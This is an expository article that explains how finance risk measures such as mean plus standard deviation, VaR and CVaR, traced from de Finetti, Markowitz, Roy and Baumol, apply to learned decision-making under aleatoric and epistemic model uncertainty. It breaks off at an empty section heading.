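# Risk measures from finance in learned decision-making under model uncertainty

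## What does a risk measure measure?

A risk measure assigns one number to an uncertain loss. Banks and insurers use risk measures to decide how much money to hold against bad outcomes, and engineers have adopted them for robots and other machines that have to act without knowing the outcome. The number is usually higher than the average loss, so that decisions based on it are cautious. One common risk measure is the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which measures spread. This formula doesn't specify which source of uncertainty the spread should reflect, and that choice can reverse a decision.

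### Loss, spread and risk

A loss is any uncertain quantity that someone wants to keep small. It can be money, minutes of delay, or a number that is 1 if some harm happens and 0 if it doesn't. Work on investments often starts from returns, where larger is better, and flips the sign. For example, the textbook chapter *Alternative Risk Measures* defines a portfolio's loss as minus its return.

Suppose a machine's yearly repair bill is 0 with probability 0.90, 100 with probability 0.08 and 1,000 with probability 0.02. The mean, which weights each value by its probability, is 28. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here about 20,000. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 141, and has the same units as the bill. The 95% quantile is the smallest amount that the bill stays at or below with probability at least 95%. Here it is 100, because the bill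 is 0 in only 90% of years but 100 or less in 98%. The finance term for this quantile is value at risk.

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires a deposit before a robot may operate. The deposit must be large enough to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover whatever costs arise, and its size is the risk. A risk-neutral agency asks for the mean (28 for the machine above), and an extremely cautious one asks for the worst case (1,000). Neither is very satisfying. A passenger in a self-driving car would not be reassured to learn that the car doesn't crash on average, and a car that had to rule out every crash could never drive. Most of the interesting risk measures fall between the mean and the worst case.

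*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a risk measure in finance mainly as the capital that a regulator requires a bank to hold against a loss. As of 2025, the global standard for market risk is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst 2.5% of cases.

The deposit also shows why measuring spread alone is not enough. Suppose the machine's owner must pay a fixed fee of 500 on top of the repairs. The standard deviation stays at 141, because the fee shifts every outcome equally, yet the owner needs 500 more. Han, Wang and Wu (2023), in *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, distinguish a deviation measure, such as the standard deviation, which captures how far a quantity is from being constant, from a risk measure, which captures the overall prospective loss relative to a benchmark of zero. The obvious way to turn the standard deviation into a risk measure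 is to add the mean to a multiple of it. With a multiplier of one, the deposit for the machine is about 169 without the fee and 669 with it.

The term is also used more loosely than this. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial text, counts the bare standard deviation among the classical risk measures. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) states that neither "risk" nor "risk measure" has a unique definition. The actuarial text also cautions that no single number can hold all the information in a distribution.

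Many risk measures are law-invariant, meaning they depend only on the probability distribution of the loss. Two machines with the same distribution of repair bills have the same measured risk, whatever causes their breakdowns. Anyone with enough records of past losses can therefore estimate the risk. But this approach requires a single distribution, and a learned system has only an estimate of it, which may be wrong.

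### Chance, and doubt about the model

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) gives the example of a navigation system for automated taxis. Traffic lights and pedestrian crossings make journey times random, even for a system that knows the city perfectly. The system also starts each day without knowing which roads are busy. It can learn this by driving on them, but the lights stay unpredictable however much it drives. The direct route through the centre is fastest on average but occasionally very slow, when heavy traffic coincides with a bad run of lights.

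The luck with the lights is aleatoric uncertainty, the chance that remains even if we know the right model. The doubt about the roads is epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about which model is right. The terms come from the Latin *alea* (dice) and the Greek *episteme* (knowledge).

Quantifying model uncertainty starts with a set of candidate models and a prior probability for each. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability that the model assigned to the observed data, then rescales the products to sum to one. The results are the posterior probabilities. When the models assign different probabilities to an event, the average of those probabilities, weighted by the posterior, is the event's posterior mean probability.

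Exact posteriors are intractable for most neural networks, so practitioners often train an ensemble of separate models and use their disagreement as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. The models can differ because each was trained on a different resampling of the data or with different randomness in the optimisation. Hoarau (2026) notes in *Can we trust our models?* that some of these techniques approximate the posterior, and that critics have questioned what kind of uncertainty they capture.

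Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. A coin toss is normally treated as pure chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance. The uncertainty that looked aleatoric came from not knowing the physics. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that, in practice, measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that more data of the same kind would not.

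Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. This works for the taxi, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose a hidden fair coin decides the outcome in region 1, and all the training data come from region 0, where outcomes have nothing to do with that coin. A million more training examples from region 0 would give no information about region 1, though a single observation from region 1 would resolve the uncertainty. The uncertainty is therefore ignorance rather than chance, even though more of the same data never reduces it. Defining epistemic uncertainty as doubt about which model is right still covers this case, while the textbook definition does so only if it also specifies where the data come from.

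### Two actions and ten models

Suppose a system must choose between actions A and B, and all that matters is whether the action causes some harm. There are ten candidate models, all equally credible given the data, so each has a posterior probability of one tenth.

For action A, nine of the ten models assign a probability of 0.01 to harm and the tenth assigns 0.11. The posterior mean probability is 0.02. The squared distances from that mean are 0.0001 for each of the nine and 0.0081 for the tenth, which average to 0.0009, so the standard deviation across the models is 0.03. For action B, all ten models assign 0.03, so the standard deviation is zero.

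On the average alone, A is better, at 0.02 against 0.03 for B. Adding one standard deviation raises A to 0.05 and leaves B at 0.03, so B becomes the better choice because of one model in ten.

So far the standard deviation has been that of the ten estimates. But the harm is itself an uncertain quantity, 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and it has a standard deviation of its own. A standard identity, the law of total variance, connects the two. Write $Y$ for the harm and $\Theta$ for the probability of harm under whichever model is right. If a model's probability is $\theta$, then under that model $Y$ has mean $\theta$ and variance $\theta(1-\theta)$. Averaging over the models gives

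$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[\Theta(1-\Theta)] + \mathrm{Var}(\Theta).$$

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) uses this split for classifiers and treats the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits the corresponding split for numerical predictions to a 2018 paper by Depeweg and colleagues.

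For action A, each of the nine models that give 0.01 has variance 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and the one that gives 0.11 has variance 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.0979. The average over all ten models, 0.0187, is the aleatoric part of the variance. Adding the epistemic part, the 0.0009 found earlier, gives a total of 0.0196, which equals 0.02 × 0.98. For action B, the whole variance, 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291, is aleatoric.

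| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean probability of harm | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Variance of the harm event | 0.0196 | 0.0291 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.0187 | 0.0291 |
| Epistemic part | 0.0009 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the event | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.03 | 0 |
| Mean plus standard deviation of the event | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Mean plus standard deviation of the estimate | 0.05 | 0.03 |

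These variances can be read as expected forecasting errors. The single-number forecast of $Y$ with the smallest expected squared error is the mean, and that error is the variance. For A, the best forecast is 0.02, with an expected squared error of 0.0196. Learning the right model before forecasting would lower the expected error to 0.0187. The epistemic part of the variance is this reduction of 0.0009, so knowing the model would improve a squared-error forecast only slightly.

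The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the penalty. With the logarithmic penalty, which leads to entropy instead of variance, about 13% of the uncertainty about A is epistemic, compared with under 5% for variance. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision and its losses, so people facing different decisions can rightly use different measures.

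### Which standard deviation?

"The standard deviation for action A" can therefore mean 0.14, the spread of the event, or 0.03, the spread of the estimate. The bottom two rows of the table both use "mean plus one standard deviation", but A is better (0.16 against 0.20) when the spread of the event is added to the mean, and B is better when the spread of the estimate is added.

For a yes-or-no harm, the variance of the event depends only on the posterior mean probability. If we replaced A's ten models with ten that all give exactly 0.02, the variance would still be 0.0196, and only its division into within-model and between-model parts would change. A penalty on the event's standard deviation is therefore the same for any set of models with the same mean, however much they disagree. Anyone who wants caution about the disagreement has to penalize the standard deviation of the models' estimates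 instead.

Published methods use the word "uncertainty" for different quantities. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) compares several methods that learn to act from a fixed dataset and use an estimate of uncertainty to make themselves pessimistic. MOPO uses the largest aleatoric standard deviation that any member of its ensemble predicts. MOReL uses the largest gap between the mean predictions of two members. The paper's own method estimates the variance, across models, of the long-run reward. For action A, MOPO's quantity would be 0.31 (the dissenting model's own standard deviation for the event), MOReL's would be 0.10, and the standard deviation across models is 0.03.

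Inconsistent terminology makes this question harder to answer. Bickford Smith and colleagues find that researchers have used "epistemic uncertainty" for quantities based on data density, information and variance, and that the popular account of "aleatoric" uncertainty conflates several entropies that are equal only in special cases. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, notes that some authors equate epistemic uncertainty with disagreement between models, and others with the number of models not yet ruled out. If only two models remain and they contradict each other, epistemic uncertainty is very high under the first definition and low under the second.

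The 0.03 for A and the zero for B describe the ten models, which may be a poor guide to how much anyone knows. Young proves that ensemble disagreement can misstate uncertainty in either direction. If training drives every model towards the same best predictor, disagreement vanishes while ignorance remains, so the models might agree about B only because of how they were trained. If the models instead fit one fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement reflects their random initialisation, at a scale the engineer sets. Both cases are idealised, and ordinary practice falls between them, so the proofs show that the estimate can fail but not how often it does.

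Hoarau proposes checking the models against actual outcomes by collecting all the cases in which they split the way they do over A and seeing whether harm follows in 2% of them. A set of models that passes this test for every pattern of agreement and disagreement is "epistemically calibrated". In such a set, once the mean is known, the spread carries no further information about whether harm will occur. Actions with A's split cause harm as often as actions on which all ten models agree on 0.02. The likelihood of harm therefore can't be a reason to treat them differently, and whether there is another good reason is a question for decision theory.

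## Where does mean plus standard deviation come from?

The formula first appeared in insurance in 1940, when the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used a rearranged form of it to work out how much of its business an insurer should pass on to a reinsurer. Economists developed related rules for investors in the 1950s and 1960s. Machine learning researchers later used the same formula with a different standard deviation.

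### De Finetti's insurer

An insurer has free capital $W$ and a set of policies. It can keep a share of each policy's premium and liability and pass the rest to a reinsurer, which makes ruin less likely but gives away some of the profit. When de Finetti studied this choice, most insurers simply kept the probability of ruin below some bound, according to *De Finetti and Markowitz mean variance approach to reinsurance and portfolio selection* (Pressacco, Serafini and Ziani, 2019). De Finetti wanted to weigh ruin against profit, so he looked for the reinsurance that reduces the risk of ruin most for a given loss of expected profit.

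The standard deviation comes in when he calculates the probability of ruin. Let $G$ be the year's profit after reinsurance, with mean $E$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The insurer is ruined if $W + G$ is negative, which means that profit has fallen more than $W + E$ below its mean. In units of standard deviations, that distance is

$$t = \frac{W + E}{\sigma}.$$

If profit follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of ruin depends only on $t$. With a fund of 50, an expected profit of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, $t$ is $(50 + 10)/30 = 2$ and the probability of ruin is 2.3%. Cutting the standard deviation to 20 raises $t$ to 3 and lowers the probability to about 0.1%. So for any fixed expected profit, minimising the standard deviation also minimises the probability of ruin. Pressacco and colleagues stress that de Finetti's concern was ruin, and that he adopted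 the variance as a substitute because it was easier to compute.

Now suppose the insurer wants $t$ to be at least $k$. Rearranging gives

$$W \ge -E + k\sigma.$$

The insurer's loss is $-G$, which has mean $-E$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The right-hand side, the fund the insurer needs, is therefore the mean loss plus $k$ standard deviations. In the example, the insurer needs −10 + 60 = 50 when $k$ is 2, which is the fund it has, and 80 when $k$ is 3. This fund is the same kind of number as the deposit that Majumdar and Pavone's agency requires from a robot's owner.

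To choose the shares, de Finetti started with an insurer that keeps every policy in full. It first reinsures the policy where doing so removes the most variance per unit of expected profit given up. Suppose two unrelated policies each have an expected profit of 2, with variances of 100 and 25. The insurer reinsures only the first policy until it keeps a quarter of it. Reinsuring the second policy then removes just as much variance per unit of expected profit, so the insurer starts to reinsure both.

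De Finetti published in Italian, in an actuarial journal, at the start of the Second World War, and financial economists overlooked the paper for decades. Barone (2006) translated its first chapter into English in *Bruno de Finetti, The Problem of Full-Risk Insurances*. Harry Markowitz, who had received a Nobel prize for the same approach, conceded priority that year in *De Finetti Scoops Markowitz*. He wrote that de Finetti had solved the problem for uncorrelated risks, but gave no algorithm for correlated ones and made an incorrect conjecture about them. Pressacco and colleagues think de Finetti's procedure probably works for many realistic patterns of correlation, and they show how to repair it where it fails.

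### Markowitz and Roy

In *Portfolio Selection* (1952), Markowitz sought to explain why investors diversify. A portfolio's expected return is a weighted average of the expected returns of its securities, so an investor who cares only about expected return can do no better than to put everything into the security with the highest. Markowitz thought diversification was common and sensible, so he rejected any rule that didn't recommend it. An earlier argument was that investors should spread their money over all the securities with the highest expected return and let the law of large numbers remove the risk. Markowitz replied that returns are too closely correlated for this to work.

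The variance of a portfolio takes these correlations into account. A portfolio split equally between two securities, each with a standard deviation of 20, has a standard deviation of about 14 if their returns are uncorrelated. If the correlation is 0.8, the portfolio's standard deviation is about 19, so diversifying reduces it very little. Markowitz observed that, for the same reason, a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less diversified than one of sixty securities from different industries.

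Markowitz called a portfolio efficient if no other offers a higher mean without more variance, or less variance without a lower mean. He left the investor to choose among the efficient portfolios and didn't combine the mean and variance into one number. He noted that using the standard deviation instead of the variance would still lead to an efficient portfolio. Unlike de Finetti, he didn't derive the variance from a probability of ruin. He remarked that replacing "risk" with "variance of return" in financial writing would usually change the meaning very little, and he recommended choosing an efficient portfolio to investors who want to avoid gambling. His analysis took the means and covariances as given. He suggested starting from past figures and letting experienced people adjust them, but said that how to form such beliefs was a separate subject.

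In the same year A. D. Roy proposed a "safety-first" rule, which is closer to de Finetti's. Roy's investor has a disaster level $d$ and wants to minimise the chance that the return falls below it. Calculating that chance requires the whole distribution of returns. Roy instead used Chebyshev's inequality, as *Risks and Rewards Minimizing Shortfall Probability* recounts, which guarantees that the chance is at most $\sigma^2/(E-d)^2$ whenever the mean return $E$ is above $d$. The portfolio with the lowest guaranteed limit is the one with the highest value of

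$$\frac{E - d}{\sigma}.$$

This is de Finetti's $t$, with $d$ in the place of $-W$.

If the disaster level is a return of −10%, a fund with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% has a ratio of 1.5, and one with a mean of 12% and a standard deviation of 16% has a ratio of about 1.4, so Roy's investor takes the first. The guaranteed limits on the chance of disaster are 44% and 53%, much higher than the chances under a normal distribution, which are about 7% and 8%. *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk* (Jansen and colleagues, 2000) reports that safety-first used to have a reputation for being impractical.

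### Baumol's floor

Under Markowitz's rule, a higher standard deviation is a drawback even when the mean is also much higher. In *An Expected Gain-Confidence Limit Criterion for Portfolio Selection*, Baumol (1963) argued that this is sometimes unreasonable. An investment with a large standard deviation can be relatively safe if its mean is high enough, because even a poor result is good compared with the alternatives.

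Fund P has a mean return of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, while fund Q has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 4. Both can be efficient in Markowitz's sense, because Q has the higher mean and P the lower standard deviation. But two standard deviations below the mean, P returns 1 and Q returns 7, so even a cautious investor seems to have little reason to choose P.

Baumol's solution was to judge a portfolio's safety by a floor, $E - K\sigma$, where $K$ is a constant, instead of by its standard deviation. An investor then discards a portfolio if another has at least as high a mean and at least as high a floor, and at least one of the two is higher. With $K = 2$, the investor discards P in favor of Q.

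Baumol's efficient set is a subset of Markowitz's. If Markowitz's rule discards a portfolio, another portfolio has at least as high a mean and no larger a standard deviation, with one of the two strictly better. That other portfolio therefore has a higher floor, so Baumol's rule also discards the first. Baumol considered the smaller set an advantage because it leaves the investor fewer portfolios to choose from, and he thought nonprofessionals might find a floor easier to understand.

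How much the set shrinks depends on $K$. Q's mean is 10 points higher than P's and its standard deviation is 2 points higher, a ratio of 5, so Q eliminates P for any $K$ up to 5. With $K = 6$, the floors are −7 for P and −9 for Q, and both funds stay in the set. $K$ is thus the amount of extra mean that makes up for one more unit of standard deviation. If returns are normal, $K$ also sets a confidence level. With $K = 2$, for example, returns fall below the floor about 2.3% of the time.

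The floor is the mean-standard-deviation measure with its sign reversed. If the loss is minus the return, its mean is $-E$, and

$$-E + K\sigma = -(E - K\sigma),$$

so the portfolio with the highest floor has the lowest measured risk. Baumol himself kept the mean as a second criterion and still left the final choice to the investor. Someone who ranks portfolios by the measure alone has gone a step further than he did.

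Roy fixes the floor and measures how many standard deviations below the mean it lies, whereas Baumol fixes the number of standard deviations and calculates the floor. The two methods can lead to different choices. Roy's investor prefers the first of the two funds in his example, but with $K = 1$ the second has the higher floor (−4 against −5) and the higher mean.

### Later comments on the floor

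The first published objection, in *A Comment on Baumol (E, L) Efficient Portfolios* (1966), was that the criterion is useful only if the investor refuses to hold riskless assets. An example suggests why. Suppose a riskless asset pays 3, and a risky fund has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 12. When the two are mixed, each extra point of standard deviation adds half a point of mean. With $K = 1$, the floor is 3 for the riskless asset, 0 for an equal mixture and −3 for the fund. The mean rises as the floor falls, so the criterion eliminates nothing. With $K = 0.25$, the floors are 3, 4.5 and 6, so the mean and the floor rise together and only the riskiest mixture survives. If the investor can also borrow without limit at 3, a riskier mixture is always available, so none survives.

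Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, made a broader criticism that applies to any fixed limit on the chance of disaster. The paper studies investors who maximise expected wealth subject to a cap on the probability of falling below a survival level. With normal returns and a cap under one half, this means that Baumol's floor must stay above the survival level. Arzac points out that under a fixed cap, no increase in expected wealth, however large, can make up for exceeding the cap even slightly. This conflicts with the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of consistent choice under risk.

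He therefore recommends listing the best portfolio for every possible cap before choosing one, but the list can include poor options when returns are not normal. In his example, three portfolios have ruin probabilities of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 and expected wealth of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. Tossing a coin between the first and the last gives the same ruin probability as the middle portfolio but higher expected wealth, about 1.0. This problem does not arise when returns are normal and the means are above the survival level, and the list is then the same as the efficient set based on mean and standard deviation.

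Karl Borch argued in 1969 that ranking investments by mean and standard deviation is illogical in general. The debate he started had virtually no effect on financial practice, according to Johnstone and Lindley's *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (2013).

Harper and St.Louis (1999), in *Regional Economic Diversification and Efficiency*, applied Baumol's criterion outside investment, to the economy of the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, where the resource industries are risky but have higher returns. Extending Baumol's original point to whole industries, they concluded that the province should keep substantial activity in the resource industries and that stability could come at a high cost.

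### The insurer's premium

Insurers use the same expression to set prices. Under the standard-deviation premium principle, the premium is the expected claim plus a loading proportional to the claim's standard deviation. According to Pressacco and colleagues, de Finetti used such a loading for correlated policies, so that the expected profit on each policy was a multiple of its standard deviation.

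The machine from the previous section has an expected yearly repair bill of 28 and a standard deviation of about 141. With a multiplier of 0.1, insurance against the bill costs about 42, which is the expected bill plus a loading of about 14. This is far below the deposit of 169, which used a multiplier of one. An insurer can charge less because it usually covers many machines. If it covers 100 that break down independently, the standard deviation of the total bill is only ten times that of a single bill, or about 1,410. The 100 loadings also add up to about 1,410, so they give the insurer a margin of one full standard deviation on the total. If all the machines had the same hidden defect and broke down together, the same loadings would cover only a tenth of the total's standard deviation.

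### Confidence bounds in machine learning

In all these uses, the standard deviation measures the spread of an outcome, such as a profit or a repair bill. Confidence bounds use the spread of an estimate instead. An algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards estimates each average, and the standard deviation of each estimate shrinks as the algorithm gathers more data.

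Suppose the rewards from options C and D each have a standard deviation of 8. The algorithm has tried C 64 times, with an average reward of 10, and D 4 times, with an average of 9. The standard deviation of an average is the standard deviation of a single reward divided by the square root of the number of trials, so it is 1 for C and 4 for D.

| | Option C | Option D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 10 | 9 | C |
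| Estimate plus one standard deviation | 11 | 13 | D |
| Estimate minus one standard deviation | 9 | 5 | C |

An algorithm that always picks the highest estimate would stay with C, even if D had merely been unlucky in its four trials, and might never correct the mistake. Exploring algorithms therefore add a multiple of the standard deviation to each estimate and pick the option with the highest total, called the upper confidence bound, which here is D. If D is really better, further trials will show it. If D's average stays at 9, twelve more trials will reduce its standard deviation to 2 and its bound to 11, level with C. After that the algorithm returns to C, having received a few mediocre rewards from D. In UCB1, a well-known version, the bonus grows slowly with the total number of trials, so an option that has gone untried for long enough gets another chance.

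This optimism makes sense only if mistakes do little harm and the algorithm can learn from them. Trying D to learn about it is too risky if a single bad trial could do serious damage, and impossible if the system has to learn from a fixed set of past data, as in offline reinforcement learning. A cautious algorithm subtracts the standard deviation and picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound, which is C.

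The sign also depends on whether larger numbers are good or bad. The estimates are −10 for C and −9 for D when written as losses. Adding one standard deviation gives −9 and −5, so C has the smaller loss. "Mean plus standard deviation" is therefore the cautious rule for losses and the adventurous one for rewards.

A lower confidence bound has the same form as Baumol's floor, but more data affects the two differently. With $K = 1$, Baumol's floor for C's next reward is about 2, and it would stay near 2 however often the algorithm tried C. The lower confidence bound is 9, and it would approach C's long-run average as the algorithm tried C more often.

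## What justifies adding standard deviations, and how many?

De Finetti's insurer and Baumol's investor both have to choose a multiplier $k$. Many losses aren't normally distributed, and the chance of a loss more than $k$ standard deviations above the mean can then be much larger than it would be under a normal distribution. But the formula can also be derived without assuming normality, and the meaning of $k$ depends on the derivation. One derivation uses the worst distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. Another starts from estimated probabilities and allows for some error in them.

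### If the loss is normal

We can write a normal loss with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as $\mu + \sigma Z$, where $Z$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The value at risk (VaR) of the loss is then $\mu$ plus $\sigma$ times the quantile of $Z$ at the same confidence level. At 95% confidence that quantile is 1.64, so the VaR is $\mu + 1.64\sigma$.

For CVaR, the constant is the average of $Z$ over the worst share $e$ of cases, which lie above the quantile $z$. This average equals $\varphi(z)/e$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. At 95% confidence, $e = 0.05$ and $\varphi(1.64)$ is about 0.103, so the constant is about 2.06 and the CVaR is about $\mu + 2.06\sigma$.

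The same argument works for any set of options whose losses share one shape and differ only in location and scale, but the number of standard deviations to add depends on the shape. Waiting times often follow an exponential distribution, whose 99% VaR lies 3.61 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. Using 2.33 for an exponential loss would set a limit that the loss exceeds in about 3.6% of cases instead of 1%.

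The normal constants can fit badly. For the machine from the first section, whose repair bill has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of about 141, they give a VaR of 261 at 95% confidence and 357 at 99%. The true values are 100 and 1,000, so the normal formula overestimates VaR at 95% and greatly underestimates it at 99%.

### Cantelli's inequality

Cantelli's inequality, named after the Italian mathematician Francesco Paolo Cantelli, holds for a loss of any shape, as long as its standard deviation is finite. For any positive $k$,

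$$P(L \ge \mu + k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

The proof is short. Let $Z = (L-\mu)/\sigma$, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and consider the quantity

$$\left(\frac{1+kZ}{1+k^2}\right)^2.$$

It is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever $Z$ is at least $k$. Its average is therefore at least the probability that $Z \ge k$. Expanding the square and using the mean and variance of $Z$ gives an average of $(1+k^2)/(1+k^2)^2 = 1/(1+k^2)$.

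This limits the probability of ruin to 20% for de Finetti's insurer, whose fund covers losses up to two standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the probability was 2.3%. If the insurer reduces the standard deviation until the fund covers three standard deviations, the limit falls to 10%, compared with a probability of 0.1% under a normal distribution. The insurer becomes safer, but without assuming normality it can't claim to be nearly as safe as the earlier calculation suggested.

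Cantelli's inequality gives a tighter bound than Chebyshev's, which Roy used for his safety-first rule. Chebyshev's bound of $1/k^2$ covers large deviations in both directions, but Roy's investor fears only downward ones. For the two funds in Roy's example, the bounds on the chance of disaster fall from 44% and 53% to 31% and 35%, and the ranking of the funds stays the same.

Cantelli's inequality gives the tightest bound possible without extra information, because some distributions meet it exactly. The ten estimates for action A are one example. Their mean is 0.02 and their standard deviation is 0.03, so the dissenting model's 0.11 is three standard deviations above the mean. The inequality limits the share of models at or above that level to $1/(1+3^2)$, or one tenth, and exactly one model in ten reaches it.

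### The worst case for a given mean and standard deviation

Cantelli's inequality starts from a multiplier and limits a probability. We can also start from a tail share $e$ and solve $e = 1/(1+k^2)$ for the multiplier, which gives

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1-e}{e}}.$$

The VaR of any loss with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is at most $\mu + k\sigma$ with this $k$. The CVaR has the same upper bound, even though it averages over the whole tail.

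To see why, split the cases into the worst share $e$ and the rest. Suppose the worst cases average $d$ above the mean. The rest must then average $ed/(1-e)$ below it. By the law of total variance, the variance of the loss is at least the variance between the two groups:

$$\sigma^2 \ge e\,d^2 + (1-e)\left(\frac{e\,d}{1-e}\right)^2 = \frac{e}{1-e}\,d^2.$$

So $d$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{(1-e)/e}$. The VaR never exceeds the CVaR at the same confidence level, so it obeys this limit too.

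CVaR equals the limit when the loss is constant within each group, so that it takes only two values. The ten estimates for action A are like this. With $e = 0.10$ the multiplier is 3, and the limit is 0.02 + 3 × 0.03 = 0.11. The worst tenth of the estimates is the one outlying estimate of 0.11, so the CVaR at 90% is also 0.11. The VaR at exactly 90% is only 0.01, because nine of the ten estimates are no higher than that, but at any higher confidence level it is 0.11. Depending on the distribution, VaR can come arbitrarily close to the limit but can't reach it.

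In *Asymptotically Optimal Distributionally Robust Solutions through Forecasting and Operations Decentralization*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2024) use such two-valued distributions for business planning. They propose that a company's forecasters give its planners just two demand scenarios, one high and one low, with the known mean and a standard deviation no larger than the known one. Under their assumptions, as the business grows, plans based on these scenarios become as good as the plans that perform best in the worst case.

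*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces worst-case calculations from a mean and a variance to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order. Li (2016), in *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures*, credits the formula for VaR to El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry (2003) and the formula for CVaR to papers from 2010 and 2011.

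### Li's theorem

Li extended the result to every law-invariant coherent risk measure, a large class that includes CVaR but not VaR. He began with spectral measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles of a loss in which larger losses never get less weight. Let $w(p)$ be the weight on the quantile at probability $p$, with an average weight of 1. For a given mean and standard deviation, the largest value of the measure is

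$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\int_0^1 w(p)^2\,dp - 1}.$$

Li proves this with duality theory from optimization, but a shorter proof uses covariance. A weighted average of the quantiles exceeds their plain average by the covariance between the weights and the quantiles, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. The standard deviation of the quantiles is $\sigma$, and that of the weights is the square root in the formula. The covariance reaches this limit when the quantiles rise in proportion to the weights. CVaR puts weight $1/e$ on the tail and zero elsewhere, so the integral is $1/e$ and the multiplier is again $\sqrt{(1-e)/e}$.

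A less conservative spectral measure is the expected value of the worse of two independent draws of the loss. Its weights are $w(p) = 2p$, the integral of $w(p)^2$ is 4/3, and the multiplier is $\sqrt{1/3}$, or about 0.58. The multiplier for a normal loss is 0.56, so guarding against every other shape raises it only slightly. For CVaR at 99%, the multiplier for an arbitrary shape is nearly four times the normal one, because measures that concentrate on a small tail depend much more on the shape of the distribution.

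Any law-invariant coherent measure is the largest of some set of spectral measures, so its multiplier is the largest of their multipliers (strictly, the least upper bound). Li assumes bounded weights but notes that this is hardly restrictive, because every such measure can be rewritten with bounded weights.

If someone knows only the mean and standard deviation and wants protection against the worst case, the theorem reduces each of these risk measures to the mean plus $k$ standard deviations. The choice of measure affects only $k$. Every positive $k$ corresponds to a worst-case CVaR with tail share $1/(1+k^2)$. For example, the worse-of-two-draws measure has the same worst-case value as the average over the worst 75% of outcomes. When the distribution is known, the tail share that makes CVaR agree with another measure depends on the distribution's shape.

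### How much the shape matters

Knowing something about the shape of the loss distribution lowers the multiplier. In *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement*, Nguyen, Shafiee and colleagues (2021) derive multipliers for losses that are symmetric about their mean, and for symmetric losses that also have a single peak. The table shows the number of standard deviations to add under each assumption.

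| What the user assumes about the loss | Measure | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | VaR | 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.33 |
| Normal | CVaR | 1.75 | 2.06 | 2.67 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | VaR | 1.49 | 2.11 | 4.71 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | CVaR | 2.11 | 2.98 | 6.67 |
| Symmetric | VaR or CVaR | 2.24 | 3.16 | 7.07 |
| Nothing beyond mean and standard deviation | VaR or CVaR | 3.00 | 4.36 | 9.95 |

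For VaR, dropping the normal assumption multiplies $k$ by 2.3 at 90% and by 4.3 at 99%. The assumption therefore matters most in the far tail, where there are the fewest observations to check it. Assuming only symmetry and a single peak is easier to defend than assuming normality, but at 99% $k$ must still be twice its value under normality.

Kuhn and colleagues point out that the worst case in the bottom row always covers some distributions that ample data would rule out, because very different distributions can have the same mean and standard deviation. For the repair bills, the multiplier of 4.36 gives 645 at 95% confidence, whereas the true CVaR is 460 and the true VaR is 100. At 99% the formula gives about 1,436, although the bill can never exceed 1,000.

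A yes-or-no harm is a loss that takes only two values, which may be implausible for a share portfolio. Action B causes harm with probability 0.03, and the standard deviation of that event is about 0.17. With a tail share of 0.03, the multiplier is 5.69, which brings the mean plus $k$ standard deviations to 1, the full loss if the harm happens. For a single harmful event, the bottom row can therefore be exact, and the multipliers based on the normal distribution have no justification.

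None of the multipliers in the table allows for errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation. Nguyen and colleagues note that a set of distributions built on estimated values will generally leave out the true distribution. They cite Roy, who thought that past data could yield means and variances at most, and that even this was optimistic.

Their remedy is to consider every mean and standard deviation near the estimates. For a single loss, we can plot the two estimates as a point and draw a circle of radius $\rho$ around it. The largest value of $\mu + k\sigma$ inside the circle exceeds the value at the centre by

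$$\rho\sqrt{1+k^2}.$$

If the radius for the repair bills is 20, the deposit at 95% confidence rises from 645 to about 734. The addition grows with $k$, so errors in the estimates matter more when the user is more cautious. Nguyen and colleagues show that for well-behaved data the radius can shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

### If the estimated probabilities are somewhat wrong

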